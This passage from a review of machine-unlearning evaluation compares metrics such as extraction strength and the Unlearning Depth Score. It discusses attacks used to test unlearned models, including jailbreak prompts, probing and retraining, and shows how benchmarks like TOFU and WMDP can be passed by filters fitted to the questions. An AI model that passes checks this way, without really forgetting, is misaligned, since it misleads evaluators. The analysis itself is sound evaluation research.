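|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit Lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
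| Exact memorization | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.605 | 0.782 |
| Membership inference, Min-K | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.532 | 0.774 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

The Unlearning Depth Score ranks first, and extraction strength is still the best metric that uses only the model's outputs. CKA, which compares the overall geometry of two models' internal states, ranks last. An edit can alter that geometry without removing any knowledge.

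Logit Lens, which ranked second, converts the state at each layer directly into word probabilities. It fails when an edit shifts the internal states into a form that this conversion cannot decode. On one question, IdkDPO had trained the model to avoid the answer "historical fiction". Logit Lens gave an erasure score of 0.80, but the Unlearning Depth Score was only 0.21, because the unedited model's later layers could still recover the answer from states copied from the edited model. The Unlearning Depth Score can also be used to find the types of question on which an edit is shallow. After IdkNLL trained one model to reply "I don't know", yes-or-no questions scored 0.62 and every other type scored below 0.05.

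The two studies disagree about membership inference, with a Q for Min-K of 0.48 in the first and 0.92 in the second. The new formula could raise 0.48 to at most 0.65, so something else must explain the rest of the gap. The most likely cause is the choice of models, since Dorna and colleagues tested compression only on models edited at the lowest learning rate, where rounding is most likely to undo the edit. If so, fragility under compression is mainly a problem for gentle edits. But a privacy score uses these metrics to measure closeness to the reference model, and in that form their Q was only 0.64 to 0.72 even in the second study. Lee, Kim and Jo also included privacy when choosing each method's best settings. GradDiff then reached a harmonic mean of 0.69, compared with 0.009 in the earlier ranking, which supports the suspicion that the selection rule caused much of its collapse.

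One reason for caution about the winning score is that Lee, Kim and Jo designed both the score and the revised test. The score also has an advantage over extraction strength because it uses a reference model trained in the same way as some of the ignorant models in the faithfulness test. That advantage cannot fully explain the result, since CKA uses the same reference model and does badly. A bigger concern is that a damaged model can get a perfect score. If an edit turns the internal states into noise, copying them ruins the unedited model's prediction, B exceeds A, and the score is 1. Lee, Kim and Jo accept that the score cannot distinguish over-erasure from ideal erasure, and advise reading it together with a retention score.

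Averaging the drops B, using only the edited model's states and no reference model, ranked the 150 models almost exactly as the full score did, with a rank correlation of 0.994. This average lacks the full score's fixed scale, so a developer could use it to compare two edits but not to tell whether either is good enough.

### Correlation before and after an attack

An earlier test required no models with known contents. Wang, Han and colleagues, in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, reason that an attack changes how a model behaves but not what it knows. A metric of knowledge should then keep edited models in the same order when somebody attacks them. They edited two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B, with four methods and three sizes of forget set, which gives 24 combinations. For each metric they computed the Pearson correlation between its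 values before and after an attack:

r = covariance(before, after) / (standard deviation before × standard deviation after).

There were four attacks:

- jailbreak prompts that tell the model not to apologise or to begin with a confident phrase;
- *probing*, which trains a simple decoder to read answers from the middle layers;
- one round of retraining on the forgotten data;
- replacing 5% of the words in the reference text with random ones.

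Of five metrics, extraction strength was the most reliable under retraining and probing, the two of the four attacks that disturbed the metrics most. ROUGE was the least reliable under every attack except probing. Perplexity scores on retained data before and after probing were negatively correlated, so models that scored better before the attack tended to score worse after it.

A metric's scores before and after an attack can be highly correlated even when the metric misses material that the models can still produce. Suppose it gives three edited models 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 before an attack, and 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 after it. The correlation is 1, although the first scores indicated almost complete forgetting. If the attack were compression, Dorna and colleagues' Q would be only about 0.12. Correlation also doesn't show what a metric measures. A metric that tracked the length of a model's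 answers could pass if the attacks didn't change that length.

The premise is also doubtful for one of the attacks, retraining on the forgotten data, because it changes the knowledge stored in the model. R accounts for this by comparing the gain with a reference model's. Wang, Han and colleagues concede that they cannot easily tell a weak metric from a weak edit, and they average over several models and methods to reduce the problem.

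Despite these differences, all three studies rank extraction strength above the other metrics that use only outputs. This is good evidence for using it on short factual answers, but weaker evidence for using it on anything else, because all three studies used TOFU and two used the same 1-billion-parameter model.

### Fitting the test questions

Even a good metric can give misleading results if the test questions are easy to recognise. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024. Of these, 82% used separate sets of forget and retain questions, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP. Thaker and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are limited measures of progress at best and misleading at worst.

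They demonstrate this with a filter that removes nothing from the model. Nearly every TOFU question or its answer contains the author's full name. The filter searches the question and the answer for names in the forget set, and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds one. With 10% of the authors to forget, it blocked 99.7% of the forget-set answers and left every retained answer unchanged. The only one it missed gave just a surname. In practice, people ask about somebody without using a full name, or about somebody who shares a name with others.

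Developers can also exploit a benchmark unintentionally. ECO (Embedding-Corrupted Prompts) uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns the target, and distorts the model's representation of the question if it does. For WMDP, ECO's developers trained the classifier on the benchmark's questions. The testing software adds a phrase containing the subject's name before every question, and the names of subjects in the retain set generally include the word "college", as in "college biology". When Thaker and colleagues removed the phrase, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 37%, worse than guessing. They tested the first version of ECO, and present the result as an example of what the benchmark permits rather than as a criticism of one method.

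Setting some questions aside for the final test would not fully prevent this. Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier on half of the multiple-choice questions and combined it with a language model. On the other half, accuracy on hazardous biology was 31.7%, about the same as RMU's 31.2%. But when they trained the classifier on WMDP's articles instead, it did no better than chance on the questions. The classifier succeeded only when it was trained on the test's format, which the held-out questions shared. They recommend holding back whole types of question, such as short answers when the public questions are multiple-choice.

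Small changes to the questions can also make a method that seemed successful fail. Thaker and colleagues joined questions together and inserted terms into them, the two changes that BLUR later adopted. When one prompt combined questions about a forgotten and a retained author, a model trained with DPO to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused to answer either part, while ECO treated the prompt as harmless and let the model name both. When "SARS-CoV-2" was a wrong option, the accuracy of a model edited with RMU fell almost to chance, while the unedited model generally did better than before.

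These were ordinary questions in plain English, not optimised attacks, so a developer cannot blame the failures on an unusually determined adversary. The critique is weaker as an objection to filters in general, because Thaker and colleagues accept that filters can work well behind a company's interface. They suggest calling that task censorship or alignment instead of unlearning. They also want each paper to state what an attacker can do, such as whether the attacker can download the weights.

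Their name filter also shows a gap in the tests of metrics. None of the 60 models in the faithfulness test was trained or equipped to hide what it had learned, so a high AUC doesn't show that a metric is reliable for a method designed around the questions. With the filter in place, ROUGE would record almost complete forgetting, while activation patching would give a score of 0 because the filter leaves the internal states unchanged.

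### Tests written for each target

If every target gets new test questions, developers have no fixed list to fit. Mahan, Yeats and colleagues pursue this idea in *Evaluating and Enhancing Generative Model Unlearning with LLM World Knowledge*, which appears in CVF's *Machine Unlearning for Vision* (2026), the proceedings of a workshop at the CVPR conference. An evaluator enters the name of the target, and a language model lists related concepts. For Star Wars, the lists include:

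| Relation to the target | Examples | After a good edit |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes unique to it | lightsabers, Chewbacca | gone |
| Attributes it shares with others | spaceships, robots | kept |
| Similar concepts | Star Trek, Battlestar Galactica | kept |
| Broader categories | space opera, film series | kept |

To decide whether an attribute is unique, the tool prompts the language model with up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the attribute was created only for the target. It then finds the two unique attributes that most often still lead the edited model to generate the target, and writes detailed captions based on them.

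An earlier version of the tool, in *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (2025), also measures whether an edit harms the concepts closest to its target most. The language model sorts shuffled lists of concepts three times by their similarity to the target. The evaluator averages the ranks and correlates them with the damage to each concept. This ranking replaces a researcher's hand-picked list of neighbours.

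But errors by the language model become errors in the score. For Mickey Mouse, the tool found no unique attributes, and the shared attributes it listed included "Nose" and "Pants". For Harry Potter, 8 of 12 published captions include his name, so those captions hardly test whether an indirect description brings him back. Mahan and colleagues expect more difficulty with specialised subjects such as medical terms, for which they suggest a stronger or more specialised language model.

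New questions don't rule out fitting either. Mahan and colleagues also used the tool to improve two erasure methods, adding the similar concepts it generated to the material to retain and the unique attributes to the material to forget. They generated separate lists for training and testing, but two lists of Star Wars's unique attributes from the same generator will probably overlap a lot. Newly written tests also make papers harder to compare, unless researchers publish their lists or run every method on the same ones.

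For text, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, in *From Chaos to Clarity*, generate test questions from a knowledge graph, a network of facts linking people, places and events. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* uses such graphs to check for facts that a model could still infer. If an edit removes a woman's home town but the model still knows which local school she attends every day, the model has not really forgotten the town. Language models judge what can be inferred from the remaining facts, and their judgements are calibrated against those of people. This makes the test harder to pass by suppressing one answer, but its results depend on how complete the graph is and how well the judge reasons.

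### What supports the image scores

Most of the evidence for image scores comes from human checks of their parts. People checked the prompts and detectors in EMMA, and the choice of concepts and the image quality in EraseBench. Wang and colleagues, in their study of entangled concepts, checked their CLIP classifier by hand on a few random cases.

These checks are useful, but they concern single prompts and images. Even if a detector agrees with people about every picture, the score can be misleading if the prompts never elicit what the model retains. EMMA's hand labels, which showed that the detector was weak on pictures from edited models, come closest to testing the measurement itself. EraseBench's comparison of image pairs tests whether an edit damages retained concepts, not whether the target is gone.

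There appears to be no test of image erasure scores like the one by Dorna and colleagues, which uses models known to lack the knowledge in question. Some of what such a test would need already exists. FADE's developers, for example, trained reference models that lack Van Gogh's style. Unlearning accuracy clearly separated these from the unedited model, but this was an easy test because there were so few models and the difference was so obvious.

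A harder test could use an invented art style, which no model could have learned from its original training data. Researchers would train one group of models on pictures in that style, with varied captions and subjects, and another on similar pictures in different styles, some wrongly labelled with the invented style's name. They could measure how well each detector and set of prompts separates the groups, and whether edited models learn the style faster during brief retraining than models that never saw it. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that activation patching could also work on diffusion models, but have not adapted their score to these models.
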